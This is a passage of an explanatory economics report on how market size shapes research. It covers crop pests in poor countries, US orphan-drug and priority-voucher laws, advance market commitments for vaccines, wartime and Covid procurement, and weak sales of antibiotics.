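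Commercial research might become more useful to poor countries even without donor funding. Brazil, Russia, India and China are doing a growing share of the world's crop research, and on average their pests resemble those of the poorest countries more than rich countries' pests do. Climate change is also pushing pests away from the equator, so Moscona and Sastry expect rich and poor farmers to increasingly face the same pests. Warming has similarly made dengue interesting to drug companies. Higher temperatures will still reduce crop output, but research better suited to poor countries' pests could offset part of the loss.

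CGIAR maintains that crop research earns society as high a return in developing countries as in rich ones, and that companies neglect it there because they can't collect that return. CGIAR has an interest in this conclusion, which is the main argument for funding it. But the Green Revolution is good evidence that neglected research can be worth doing. The main lesson for donors may be to put breeding stations among the people they are supposed to help.

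### Could AI be a worse fit?

Acemoglu warned in his 2022 lecture that AI could become the "mother of all inappropriate technologies". Part of his argument is that as companies get better at targeting research, other people are less likely to benefit from it by accident. A breeder who selects plants in a field gets whatever survives there, whereas genetic engineering lets a company target a single insect. Large collections of data similarly let a company test thousands of small variations of other products on its own customers and keep whichever they prefer.

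Acemoglu also fears that poorer countries, where many people need routine jobs, will import automation that removes those jobs. Companies in rich countries are developing automation that suits places with plenty of capital and highly educated staff. As in the wider debate about AI and jobs, whether workers will lose jobs is a separate question from whether research will serve human needs.

Genetic engineering gives the argument about precision some support. In principle, breeders who work directly on a plant's genes do not need to grow generations of plants among the pests they want to defeat, so an American laboratory could have worked on the stalk borer. But companies have used genetic engineering almost entirely against the pests of rich countries. Because it did not change who was paying, this more powerful and more general tool did not broaden the range of problems people worked on.

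A long tradition in economics holds instead that the most important knowledge is useful nearly everywhere and spreads. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) starts from the premise that firms in poorer countries can rapidly adopt the leaders' techniques. It treats a poor match between technology and local conditions as one of several obstacles, alongside weak schools, bad management and lack of credit. Moscona and Sastry's results are compatible with this view, because a 30 percent fall in transfers leaves 70 percent of them, and the effect is for seeds. Seeds are unusually sensitive to local conditions, whereas a mobile phone, for example, needs far less adaptation to work in Kenya.

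Many inventions contain both kinds of knowledge. In RNA interference, a plant carries genetic material that switches off a gene an insect needs to live. Scientists developed the method over decades, and in principle it can be used against many insects, though some respond to it much better than others. Companies used it to develop maize that switches off a gene in the rootworm. CGIAR saw little prospect that this maize would directly help farmers outside rich countries. It was probably right about the seed but too pessimistic about the method, which might be adapted to the pests those farmers face.

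### When research for machines would also help people

Moscona and Sastry's model makes it possible to say how much a second user gains. They write the quality of a technology as

$$\theta = A^{\alpha}B^{1-\alpha},$$

where $A$ is general knowledge, $B$ is the average level of knowledge about the particular problems a user faces, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the general part. They hold $A$ fixed in order to study pests. Suppose instead that research for the first user improves $A$ and the knowledge of that user's own problems by the same factor. If a fraction δ of the second user's problems are ones the first user doesn't have, and nobody works on those, the second user's gain as a share of the first user's (in logarithms) is

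$$s = 1-(1-\alpha)\,\delta.$$

With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, the second user gets 85 percent of the gain. If δ rises to 1, so that the two users have no particular problems in common, $s$ falls to α because the second user benefits only from the general part.

Patients would be in roughly this position if data centres were the first users of research. Maize farmers in different countries share many pests, while people and servers have no diseases in common, so research for machines would help people only about as far as it is general-purpose. Suppose such research doubles the quality of technology for machines. The quality of technology for people then rises by 74 percent if α is 0.8, but by only 15 percent if α is 0.2. Cheaper chips and AI models that reason better probably have an α near 0.8, since biologists can use them too. A cooling system designed for one kind of server has an α near 0.2.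 The stalk borer analogy therefore fits specialised research well and general-purpose research poorly, and the later projection for human-facing research depends on the mix of the two.

General progress also has to make up for specific knowledge that goes out of date. When stalk borers became resistant to Bt maize, $B$ fell for African farmers even though no research had been lost. If α is 0.5 and half of a user's specific knowledge stops working, general knowledge has to double to keep quality the same.

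Better general tools can also make the missing specific research cheaper. By the earlier formula for research effort, halving the cost of research would make up for halving the market, so there would be strong reason for optimism if AI made research on human needs much cheaper. But if machine owners bid up the price of computing, part of the saving would disappear, and some costs have little to do with computing. For example, testing new maize against stalk borers still requires planting it in an infested field and waiting for the harvest.

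## US laws that reward drugs for small markets

Some diseases attract little research even in rich countries because few people have them. *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006) reports that by 1982 American regulators had approved only 36 drugs for rare diseases. Companies sometimes shelved a promising compound because they could not patent it, or because trials would have cost more than the drug could earn. Patient groups lobbied for a remedy, and Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983.

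### What the Orphan Drug Act offers

At first, a company had to show that it could not expect to recover its costs from American sales. This was hard to prove and few companies responded, so in 1984 Congress added a simpler rule that counts a disease as rare if fewer than 200,000 Americans have it. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) cites a government inspector's report that called the 200,000 limit "an arbitrary ceiling", based on estimates for narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis. More than 200,000 Americans now have multiple sclerosis.

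The law gives the developer of a qualifying drug three main benefits:

- For seven years after approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will not approve a competitor's version of the drug for the same rare use.
- The company gets a tax credit for part of what it spends on clinical trials. The credit was 50 percent until a 2017 tax law cut it to 25 percent.
- The FDA waives its application fee, which was worth about $1 million in 2008, according to The Scientist's *The Orphan Drug Act Turns 25*.

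Trials make up about two-thirds of the cost of developing a drug, according to the estimate Yin uses. A 50 percent credit therefore cut the total cost by a third. In the earlier formula for research effort, this has the same effect as a 50 percent larger market. At 25 percent, the credit has the same effect as a market only 20 percent larger.

### How much of the growth came from the law?

Bagley and colleagues report that the FDA approved 10 drugs for rare diseases in the decade before the law and 274 between 2006 and 2015. But much else changed over those years, so Yin compared the number of new clinical trials from 1981 to 1994 for 1,023 long-recognised rare diseases with the number for 148 diseases that were uncommon but had too many patients to qualify.

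Trials for the rare diseases rose from an average of 11 a year before 1984 to 72 a year afterwards. Trials for the comparison diseases, which the law did not cover, also rose, from 19 a year to 70. After allowing for this general growth, Yin estimates that the law increased trials for rare diseases by 68 percent. If its benefits were equivalent to a 50 percent larger market, the elasticity of research effort with respect to market size was about 1.3. This is well above the 1/2 that Agarwal and Gaule found across diseases, though exclusivity and the fee waiver may explain part of the difference.

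The estimate may be too high. Yin had only three years of data from before the 1984 rule, and in those years trials for rare diseases were already growing faster (from 7 to 16) than trials for the comparison diseases (from 15 to 24). Companies may also have moved money from the comparison diseases to the rare ones, which would exaggerate the effect. But a second test also found an effect. Six diseases, including AIDS, outgrew the 200,000 limit during the period, and new trials for them then fell by about 30 percent relative to similar diseases.

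The published version, *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008), found a lasting increase only for the more common rare diseases. For the rarest, the law mainly added a one-time batch of drugs, probably because companies finished projects they had shelved. Yin's explanation is that a tax credit lowers costs but doesn't raise revenue, so it has less effect where potential revenue is small. The contrast is based on few diseases, since only nine of the 1,023 in the working paper had more than 100,000 patients.

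Yin's data end in 1994, before most of the growth in approvals. New science contributed a lot to the later increases. Companies apply for orphan status, called a designation, while a drug is still in development. The FDA granted fewer than 100 designations a year until scientists completed the Human Genome Project in 2003. In 2017, it granted 476. Genetic tests now help companies find the patients most likely to respond to a drug, which can make trials smaller and less likely to fail.

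Insurers also pay far more than they did in 1983. The median orphan drug cost nearly $100,000 a year in 2015, almost 20 times as much as the median for other drugs. Insurers accept such prices partly because these patients rarely have another treatment, and partly because there are too few of them to strain a budget. Kalydeco treats cystic fibrosis, which affects about 30,000 Americans, and targets a mutation that only 4 to 5 percent of patients have. It earned its maker $700 million in 2016, more than five times the $130 million a year that a new drug needs to break even by Dubois and colleagues' lower estimate.

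Bagley and colleagues accept that there would be fewer orphan drugs without the Orphan Drug Act, but conclude that it now has less influence on whether companies develop a drug. The exclusivity it grants often adds little to patent protection. It outlasted the patents on half of the orphan drugs approved from 1985 to 1994, but on only 18 percent of those approved from 2005 to 2014. Even after all protection ends, a market may be too small to attract a competitor. Only 27 percent of orphan drugs faced generic competition, compared with 50 percent of other drugs.

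### Dividing common diseases into rare ones

The main criticism of the law is that it rewards companies for drugs they would have developed anyway. Companies can qualify by dividing a common disease into rare ones, a practice known as "salami slicing". Cancers are easy to divide by organ and genetic mutation, and the leukaemia drug Gleevec has seven separate orphan approvals.

Yin estimates that about a quarter of the trials the law generated were for artificial subgroups of larger diseases. At least 10 percent were trials that companies would have run anyway and had relabelled. When patient numbers for the six diseases passed the limit, trials for subgroups small enough to qualify nearly quadrupled. Doctors prescribed drugs approved for subgroups of common diseases more than three times as often as other orphan drugs with a similar number of eligible patients, which suggests that many prescriptions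 went to patients outside the approved subgroup.

The law's defenders can reply that many subgroups are medically real. Yin attributes about 60 of the 240 orphan drugs then on the market to artificial subgroups, but another 60 to better targeting of treatments. Half of all orphan drugs approved in the United States are the first of their kind. *The US Orphan Drug Act* reports that at least 9 percent of orphan drugs became blockbusters and that companies had revived 14 discontinued products as orphan drugs, but still recommends keeping the seven years of exclusivity.

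Bagley and colleagues reason that if doctors learned something from the trials for an additional use, more patients should get the drug after that use is approved. They tested this on Humira, an arthritis drug that has four orphan approvals and was the best-selling drug in the United States in 2017. After its approvals for childhood arthritis and childhood Crohn's disease, spending on patients with those conditions barely changed. But for hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, spending in their insurance data rose from $1.75 million in the year before approval to over $10 million in the year after. So it is hard to write a rule that excludes every wasteful approval without losing useful ones.

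Recovering subsidies later may be easier. Japan makes companies repay research subsidies once a drug's annual sales pass 100 million yen, and Bagley and colleagues suggest something similar for the American tax credit. The problem could get worse because AI has made candidate drugs cheap to find. Santoro (2026) argues in ProMarket that companies can now seek many more orphan designations, including for subtypes of common diseases. He still thinks the law subsidises the right stage, since clinical trials remain expensive.

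In 2026, Congress limited an orphan drug's exclusivity to the use that the FDA has approved. The law overrode *Catalyst v. Becerra*, in which an appeals court had ruled that exclusivity covered the whole rare disease, as Wilson Sonsini's *Congress Reauthorizes the Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* explains. The case concerned amifampridine, an old drug for rare muscle-weakening diseases. Its European price rose from $1,600 to $60,000 a year after it won orphan approval there.

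Congress has widened the exemption from Medicare price negotiation for rare-disease drugs. Under the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, a drug was exempt only if all its approved uses were for a single rare disease, so a company could lose the exemption by winning approval for a second disease. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 extended the exemption to drugs for any number of rare diseases, starting with the prices for 2028. If the FDA later approves such a drug for a common disease, the wait of 7 or 11 years before negotiation runs from that approval instead of the first. The change removes a reason to avoid testing a drug on a second rare disease, but it also makes it more profitable to slice a common disease into rare ones.

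### Vouchers for a faster review

Exclusivity is worth little if patients can't pay for the drug. The priority review voucher instead rewards the developer with something that has value in a different market. Ridley and colleagues proposed it in 2006, according to *The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulatory response*, and Congress adopted it for tropical diseases in 2007. Congress extended it to drugs for rare childhood diseases in 2012 and to drugs against threats such as biological weapons in 2016.

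When the FDA approves an eligible drug, the developer receives a voucher. The holder can use it for any other drug, and the FDA then aims to finish reviewing that drug in 6 months instead of 10. For a drug that will earn $1.5 billion a year, selling it four months earlier could bring in an extra $500 million. Companies have used vouchers on drugs for conditions including diabetes, arthritis and HIV. A developer without a high-selling drug of its own can sell the voucher, so expected sales to well-insured patients fund the reward.

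GAO's *FDA’s Priority Review Voucher Programs* (2020), a review by Congress's auditors, counted 31 vouchers awarded by September 2019, of which companies had sold 17. Known prices ranged from $67.5 million in 2014 to $350 million in 2015. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Rare paediatric disease voucher programme makes long awaited US return* reports that prices were around $150 million in 2025 and that Jazz Pharmaceuticals sold a voucher for $200 million in January 2026. Egetis Therapeutics has since agreed to a price of $190 million for a voucher that the FDA granted in September 2026. Prices depend on supply, so awarding more vouchers could make each one a weaker incentive.

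### New research or old drugs?

Most evidence suggests that vouchers have started little new research. GAO describes a 2017 study by Jain and colleagues, which found no increase in tropical disease drugs entering trials after the scheme began. *Priority without progress* reviews all 14 vouchers awarded for tropical diseases up to 2024 and finds that the typical drug won FDA approval 8.7 years after another country's regulator first approved it or an affected country first used it. The scheme excludes drugs whose active ingredient the FDA has already approved, but some drugs long used abroad can still qualify.

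*Impact Of The Priority Review Voucher Program On Drug Development* (Hwang, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) found no change in how many new drugs for childhood diseases started or completed trials, though drugs became more likely to move from the first phase of trials to the second. The patient group NORD, in *Congress* (2024), credits the voucher program with more than 60 treatments. But the FDA had awarded 63 of these vouchers by February 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA’s rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill* (2026). NORD's figure therefore seems to assume that nearly every rewarded drug exists because of the reward.

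The reward favours drugs that are nearly finished, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a drug entering trials has a one-in-ten chance of approval, approval would take ten years, and investors want a return of 10 percent a year. A $200 million voucher is worth only about $8 million to them today. A company whose drug is already in use abroad may be able to collect almost the full $200 million for little more than the cost of an American application.

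A voucher can still be decisive for organisations with small budgets. All seven developers that GAO contacted said vouchers had influenced their decisions, although they had an interest in saying so. One small non-profit relied entirely on selling its voucher to make its drug available to patients. A $200 million voucher is worth about three times what DNDi spent on fexinidazole, though it would not pay for a typical commercial drug.

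The tropical disease scheme has no expiry date. The childhood disease scheme lapsed in December 2024, and Congress revived it in February 2026, but only until September 30, 2029. Akin's *Congress Rallies to Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* notes that the same law orders GAO to study the scheme's effectiveness. The FDA wants to make the scheme permanent, according to FDA Law Blog's *Enough Will They-Won’t They! FDA Pushes for Permanent Rare Pediatric Disease PRVs* (2026). Short renewals weaken the incentive, because a company that starts work today is unlikely to have an approved drug by 2029. The FDA also has a commissioner's voucher, which companies cannot sell, but it put that scheme on hold in November 2026 (Barrie, *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice*, 2026).

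### Rare patients and poor patients

The two laws deal with different kinds of small market. Soliris, a drug for an extremely rare blood disease, costs about $440,000 a year, so 300 insured patients would bring in the $130 million a year that a new drug needs. Sleeping sickness has up to three times that many reported cases, but almost none of the patients could pay such a price. So seven more years without competitors would be worth a lot to the maker of Soliris but almost nothing to the maker of a sleeping sickness drug.

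A voucher can bring money into a market with no paying patients, but it rewards companies for getting a drug approved rather than for treating people. Olliaro and Torreele (2024) object in *The priority review voucher* that a company can collect one without making the drug available or affordable to the people who need it. A voucher alone would not have kept eflornithine in production, and neither would a prize for a successful trial.

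Both laws also depend on a prosperous drug market. If people's incomes fell and governments did not make up the difference, insurers could no longer pay $440,000 a year to treat a rare disease. Vouchers would lose value too, because four extra months of drug sales would earn less.

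## Governments as the customer

A government can also pay for the product itself, to use or give away. The United States did this for weapons and medicines during the Second World War and for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. A group of donors did the same for a childhood vaccine starting in 2007.

### Wartime research contracts

Before World War II, the American government rarely paid for research outside its own laboratories. In June 1941 President Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, to find and fund research that would help win the war. It signed more than 2,000 contracts worth about half a billion dollars. Over a fifth of the money went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which ran the main radar laboratory. OSRD covered its contractors' costs, and most could keep their patents as long as the government could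 use the inventions for free. Companies therefore got push funding during the war and could hope to sell their inventions commercially afterward.

Medicine received about 5 percent of the money, much of it for conditions that affected soldiers. Malaria mostly affected poor people, but it got one of the largest medical programmes because American troops were catching it in the Pacific and Japan had captured Java, the source of most of the world's quinine. Researchers screened about 14,000 compounds and settled on chloroquine, which was a standard malaria treatment in poor countries for decades.

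Penicillin shows how the contracts worked. Alexander Fleming discovered it in London in 1928, and by 1941 a team at Oxford had shown that it could treat infections in people. But the team could make so little that they recovered the drug from patients' urine and reused it. British companies were busy with other war work, so two members of the team, Howard Florey and Norman Heatley, took the mould to the United States.

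A government farm laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, raised penicillin yields by feeding the mould corn steep liquor, a waste product of making cornstarch. OSRD's medical committee persuaded rival drug companies to share what they learned, and paid for clinical trials and the penicillin used in them. The War Production Board then organised the expansion of production. Companies learned to grow the mould in deep tanks instead of shallow bottles, and American output rose more than 300-fold, from 21 billion units in 1943 to about 6.8 trillion in 1945.

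OSRD also paid chemists to make penicillin without mould. They produced no usable supply during the war, and the first full laboratory synthesis came only in 1957. A private company might have hesitated to fund both methods, but the government had more to lose from a delay than from a failed contract.

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) uses data on every invention OSRD funded to study what happened after the contracts ended. Patents from OSRD contracts were a small share of all American wartime patents, but a much larger share in radar and other electronics. The contracts helped create clusters of inventors in particular places and fields, and high-tech start-ups and jobs grew there too. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted towards the technologies OSRD had supported.

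Gross and Sampat's explanation is that firms and engineers benefit from being near others in the same field, so a cluster keeps attracting more of them. This resembles the path dependence in Acemoglu's model, where past advances make the next ones easier. If they are right, a few years of unusual spending can change the direction of research for a generation. But the wartime contracts may not be the only cause, because OSRD often chose places already strong in science and the military kept buying electronics throughout the Cold War.

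People who want a wartime-style effort on another problem usually cite the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat argue that the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which started that project and dozens of others, is a better guide, especially in a crisis. But they caution against generalising from it, because in wartime the armed forces knew what they needed and used the results themselves, and scientists were willing to drop their own work to help.

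### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year, according to a 2007 World Health Organization estimate. A vaccine existed, but it covered the strains common in rich countries. Vaccines that also covered the strains common in poor countries were in late clinical trials.

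Developing a vaccine doesn't guarantee that anyone will make enough of it. Suppose a factory costs $100 million to build and can then make 100 million doses for $1 each. The company needs $2 a dose to break even. But once it has built the factory, a buyer can offer $1.20, and the company will lose less by accepting than by leaving the factory idle. A company that expects this will build a smaller factory or none at all. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

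An advance market commitment (AMC) is meant to solve this problem. Before a company invests, donors make a binding promise to top up the price of any vaccine that meets a set standard. In return, the company agrees to keep the price low. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) describes this as a premium on the first doses in exchange for a long-term supply at a more sustainable price.

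In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to a pilot for pneumococcal vaccines. Gavi, an international organisation that buys vaccines for poor countries, ran it from 2009. Under the terms described in *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), companies competed for ten-year supply contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose, which Gavi and the countries receiving the vaccine would pay. A company that promised to supply 30 million doses a year, 15 percent of the expected need of 200 million, would also receive 15 percent of the fund ($225 million) as a top-up on its first doses.

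The top-up was $3.50 a dose, so the company at first received $7. The $225 million would run out after about 64 million doses, a little over two years of supply. If it sold everything it had promised at the maximum price, its revenue over ten years would be:

| | Doses | Revenue per dose | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the top-up | 64 million | $7.00 | $450 million |
| After the top-up | 236 million | $3.50 | $825 million |
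| Whole contract | 300 million | $4.25 on average | $1,275 million |

The top-up is less than a fifth of this revenue, but it arrives early, when the company has to recover the cost of its factory.

Dividing the fund by promised capacity matters because a simple subsidy for each dose would give a company little reason to build a large factory. At $3.50 a dose, $1.5 billion pays for about 430 million doses. A sole supplier making 20 million doses a year would collect the whole fund in about 21 years, while one making 200 million a year would collect it in about two. Under the pilot's rule, the smaller supplier would get only a tenth of the fund.

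### Did the commitment save lives?

In the first round in 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, and both later expanded their supply. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and suppliers were delivering more than 160 million doses a year, enough to immunise over 50 million children. By 2018, nearly half of the children in the target group had received all three doses, a higher proportion than in the rest of the world. India, by far the most populous of the 73 countries, introduced the vaccine only in 2017, and at first in just a few states.

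Kremer and colleagues report that the vaccine reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. At the initial prices, it cost only $83 for each year of healthy life (DALY) it saved. But these estimates don't show how much of the benefit came from the AMC, since companies might have developed and supplied the vaccine without the pledge. Kremer and colleagues, who all helped design the pilot, acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it.

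Their best evidence is a comparison with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi supported purchases of this vaccine over a similar period, but without an AMC. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster, and shortages were less severe. If pneumococcal vaccination had spread as slowly as rotavirus vaccination, 67 million fewer infants would have received the vaccine, and over 12 million more DALYs would have been lost.

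Donors had committed about $1.24 billion of the fund by then. If the AMC caused the whole difference, the top-ups cost about $100 per DALY saved, before counting the ordinary price of the extra doses. That would be good value, but a comparison with only one other vaccine is weak evidence. GSK supplied both vaccines, but the other main supplier was Pfizer for pneumococcus and Merck for rotavirus, and that difference could explain part of the gap. An outside evaluation, *Unjournal Evals*, describes further robustness checks on the paper's estimates as an obvious next step.

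The pilot is much weaker evidence that a purchase promise can start new research. GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines were already in late trials when donors made the pledge, and both companies could also sell them in rich countries. In 2019 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was paying $137 a dose, while Gavi was paying $2.90. The AMC therefore mainly increased supply and made the vaccines available sooner. The best evidence of an effect on research is a third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, which qualified in 2019 and was somewhat cheaper to make. Part of the fund was still available for new suppliers, which may have encouraged the institute, but the institute had also received substantial push funding.

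Some activists objected that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that the price also had to cover factories and persuade companies to take part, since a low price for Gavi might lead richer countries to demand one too. In one of their calculations, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if the lower price carried only a 4 percent risk that the companies would refuse, because a refusal would lead to many more deaths than the savings could prevent elsewhere. The percentage depends on how donors would spend those savings. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, because both companies stayed when the price fell to $2.90.

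### Designing a commitment for a distant vaccine

Kremer and Rachel Glennerster originally proposed AMCs in 2004 for vaccines that did not yet exist, such as one against malaria. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2022), Kremer, Levin and Snyder find that the best design depends heavily on how far development has progressed.

When a vaccine is nearly finished, donors can judge from trial results whether it is likely to work, but the company knows more about production costs. The main task is to get enough factories built, so payments should depend on production capacity. When a vaccine is a distant prospect, researchers know much more than donors about which approach might succeed, which strengthens the case for a pull incentive, a promise to pay for a vaccine once it is developed. Kremer and colleagues still want grants for early research alongside that promise.

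Donors who promise to buy a vaccine long before it is developed also need some protection against one that meets the technical standard but that nobody wants. Requiring recipient countries to pay part of the price gives donors that protection, because countries will not buy a vaccine that is too awkward to use. When a vaccine is nearly finished, donors already know roughly what they are getting, and requiring these payments may only delay its use.

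The pilot kept money back for later suppliers because its sponsors wanted competition to lower prices and prevent shortages. For a distant vaccine, this reduces the reward for being first. Suppose, as in the earlier voucher example, that a project has a one-in-ten chance of success, will take ten years and must return 10 percent a year. A $1.5 billion reward is then worth about $58 million to the company today, or about $19 million if the company expects to share it equally with two later rivals. Kremer and Glennerster preferred to give the whole reward to one supplier, with a price cap and penalties for interrupting supply, though such a contract could be hard to enforce over decades.

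Kremer and colleagues suspect that distant targets would bring larger benefits, but politics favours near ones. A company with a nearly finished vaccine has a strong reason to lobby for a commitment, and politicians gain little from a success that comes after they leave office. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several commitments together, some for near targets and some for distant ones.

### Covid-19: research, factories and orders

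Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced in May 2020, combined research funding, payments for factories and purchase orders. GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) puts the total at at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. Awards generally paid for development, including clinical trials, from March to June 2020, and for manufacturing or doses from July onwards.

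The table below uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021). The last column shows the value of each order divided by the number of doses.

| Developer | Separate development award | Purchase order | Doses ordered | Order value per dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | none | $5.97 billion | 300 million | $19.90 |
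| Moderna | $954 million | $4.94 billion | 300 million | $16.47 |
| AstraZeneca/Oxford | none | $1.2 billion | 300 million | $4.00 |
| Johnson & Johnson | $456 million | $1 billion | 100 million | $10.00 |
| Novavax | none | $1.6 billion | 100 million | $16.00 |
| Sanofi/GSK | $31 million | $2.04 billion | 100 million | $20.40 |
| Merck/IAVI | $38 million | none | none | n/a |

Purchase orders come to about $16.8 billion, more than 11 times the $1.5 billion in separate development awards. But that ratio exaggerates the role of buying, because some orders also paid for other work. The Congressional Research Service (2022) listed AstraZeneca and Novavax among the companies with government agreements for development and manufacturing. Pfizer's order was closer to a pure promise to buy, since the company would be paid only for doses of a vaccine that regulators had authorised.

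The government paid for factories as well. In June 2020 it gave Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer, an order worth about $628 million to expand production, according to the US health department's fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020). It also paid Corning $204 million to expand its production of glass vials, and other companies to make more needles and syringes, because a shortage of any of these could have delayed vaccination.

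Companies normally wait for trial results before they start large-scale production. Under Warp Speed they started during the trials, and GAO (2021) found that they also combined or overlapped phases of testing. If a vaccine failed, the doses and part of the factory investment would be wasted. The health department said this approach "increases the financial risk, but not the product risk", because the vaccine still had to pass its trials.

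Building capacity for a pandemic vaccine was worth the risk that the vaccine would fail. Economists writing for the IMF (2021) estimated that in early 2021 capacity for one more course was worth $500 to $1,000 to society, while contracts paid $6 to $40 a course. At $500, capacity for 10 million courses was worth $5 billion. If the vaccine had only a one-in-four chance of working, the expected benefit was still $1.25 billion, enough to justify a very expensive factory. But a company that expected $20 a course could earn at most $200 million from those sales if the vaccine succeeded, and nothing if it failed.

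Snyder, Tabarrok and colleagues (2021) therefore recommend that buyers who want speed pay for factories directly and accept most of the risk of failure, while keeping some reward for early delivery. But paying for capacity does not guarantee that it will work well. In early 2021, a mix-up at Emergent's Baltimore factory spoiled enough of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for about 15 million doses.

### How much did the market explain?

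Agarwal and Gaule used their elasticity of about 1/2 (0.43) to estimate how much Covid research market size alone would have produced. They measured each market by deaths, giving more weight to deaths in richer countries. In their middle scenario, in which an uncontrolled pandemic would have killed about 30 million people, the elasticity implies 150 Covid trials in 2020, but researchers started 1,433.

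The calculation leaves out the economic cost of lockdowns, which gave governments reason to pay far more for vaccines than the deaths prevented would justify. Covid was also a new disease, so researchers had not yet exhausted the obvious ideas and had no established treatments to compete with. Counting trials also gives a small, poorly designed study the same weight as a trial of 40,000 people. The market that companies expected may therefore explain more of the response than the tenfold gap suggests.

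Public institutions and motives other than profit clearly mattered too. Agarwal and Gaule found that the sponsors of 88 percent of Covid trials had not run a trial on respiratory infections in the previous five years. Public institutions ran 70 percent of Covid trials, only somewhat more than their share of about 60 percent of all trials in 2019. Private companies played a larger part in vaccines. Vaccine projects led by a company, alone or with a public partner, reached laboratory testing about two months earlier than purely public ones.

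Early funding also seems to have sped up vaccine development. Among 222 vaccine projects, American and Chinese ones moved about two months faster than those elsewhere. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that the difference came from early support such as Warp Speed, because all the developers could sell to the same world market. This is plausible, but the countries also differed in their regulators, their existing research and how soon the virus reached them.

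Pfizer's vaccine, which in December 2020 became the first to win US authorisation, had public support even though it received no American development award. *Which roads lead to access?* reports that Pfizer's partner BioNTech received public grants and loans, and that the vaccine benefited from publicly funded advance orders. The paper found evidence of public investment in 12 of the 14 vaccines it compared.

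The loss to research on other diseases was small and brief. Trials for them fell by about 10 percent in the middle of 2020, but Agarwal and Gaule estimate that the fall for the whole year was less than 2 percent.

### What the money bought, and how quickly

The wartime contracts paid for new knowledge as well as production. Penicillin went from the laboratory to mass production in about three years, and the investment in electronics influenced American invention for decades. The pneumococcal pledge mainly secured capacity and a lower price. The first supply contracts came three years after the pledge, and the vaccine took another eight years to reach nearly half of the children. Warp Speed mainly paid for speed and capacity, and the first vaccines were authorised about nine months after the first development award.

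All three efforts started from science that others had already paid for. The Oxford team had shown that penicillin worked, companies had developed pneumococcal vaccines for rich countries, and government-funded scientists had studied RNA vaccines for decades before Covid. Public buyers can therefore turn promising science into a product quickly, but these cases are weak evidence that a promise to buy would produce the science itself.

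Government support can also disappear quickly. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that Pfizer and Moderna had made. Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026) warn in *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* that increased scrutiny of such funding could threaten decades of progress.

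If ordinary customers for medicine became scarce, governments would also have less existing research and manufacturing capacity to draw on. Pfizer could respond to Covid within months because years of selling other medicines had paid for its laboratories, factories and trial staff. A government that permanently replaced those customers would have to maintain all of this itself, even in years without an emergency.

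## Antibiotics

A good new antibiotic can lose money even where every patient has insurance, because doctors try not to use it. One hopeful answer to the forecast is that AI will make research cheap enough to continue without much revenue, and antibiotics are a way to test that. MIT researchers began using AI to look for antibiotics in 2018, so some evidence is already available.

The need for new antibiotics is large. Resistant infections caused about 1.27 million deaths in 2019, according to *Agentic Discovery of Non-Canonical Antimicrobial Peptides with AMPGAN v3* (2026). *SyntheMol-RL* (Swanson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites 4.95 million deaths linked to resistance that year, a figure that includes people who might have died even if the usual drugs had worked. In the United States, resistant infections kill an estimated 35,000 people a year, according to *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced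 in Congress to boost antibiotic development*, published by CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota.

### Why a useful drug sells so little

Bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic as people use it, so hospitals save new ones for infections that older drugs can't treat. Few patients have such infections, and most take the drug for no more than two weeks, whereas someone with diabetes may take a pill every day for decades. For other infections, an old generic usually works and costs far less. American hospitals have another reason to choose the generic, because Medicare usually pays them a fixed sum for a patient's whole stay, whichever drug they use.

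Much of a new antibiotic's value lies in having it ready if resistance spreads, but customers pay only for the doses they use. *Small-Molecule Antibiotic Drug Development* puts the cost of developing an antibiotic at $1.5 billion and average sales at only $46 million a year. At that rate, an antibiotic would earn $184 million over four years, while the median cancer drug earned $1.7 billion in its first four. *The Next Frontier* gives peak sales of $100 million to $500 million a year for most antibiotics, though a drug's best year is a poor guide to its average.

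Companies prefer to develop cancer drugs even though they cost more to develop than drugs against infections. *Pandemic preparedness* reports an average cost of $1.3 billion for drugs against infections, including failed trials, and $2.7 billion to $4.5 billion for cancer drugs.

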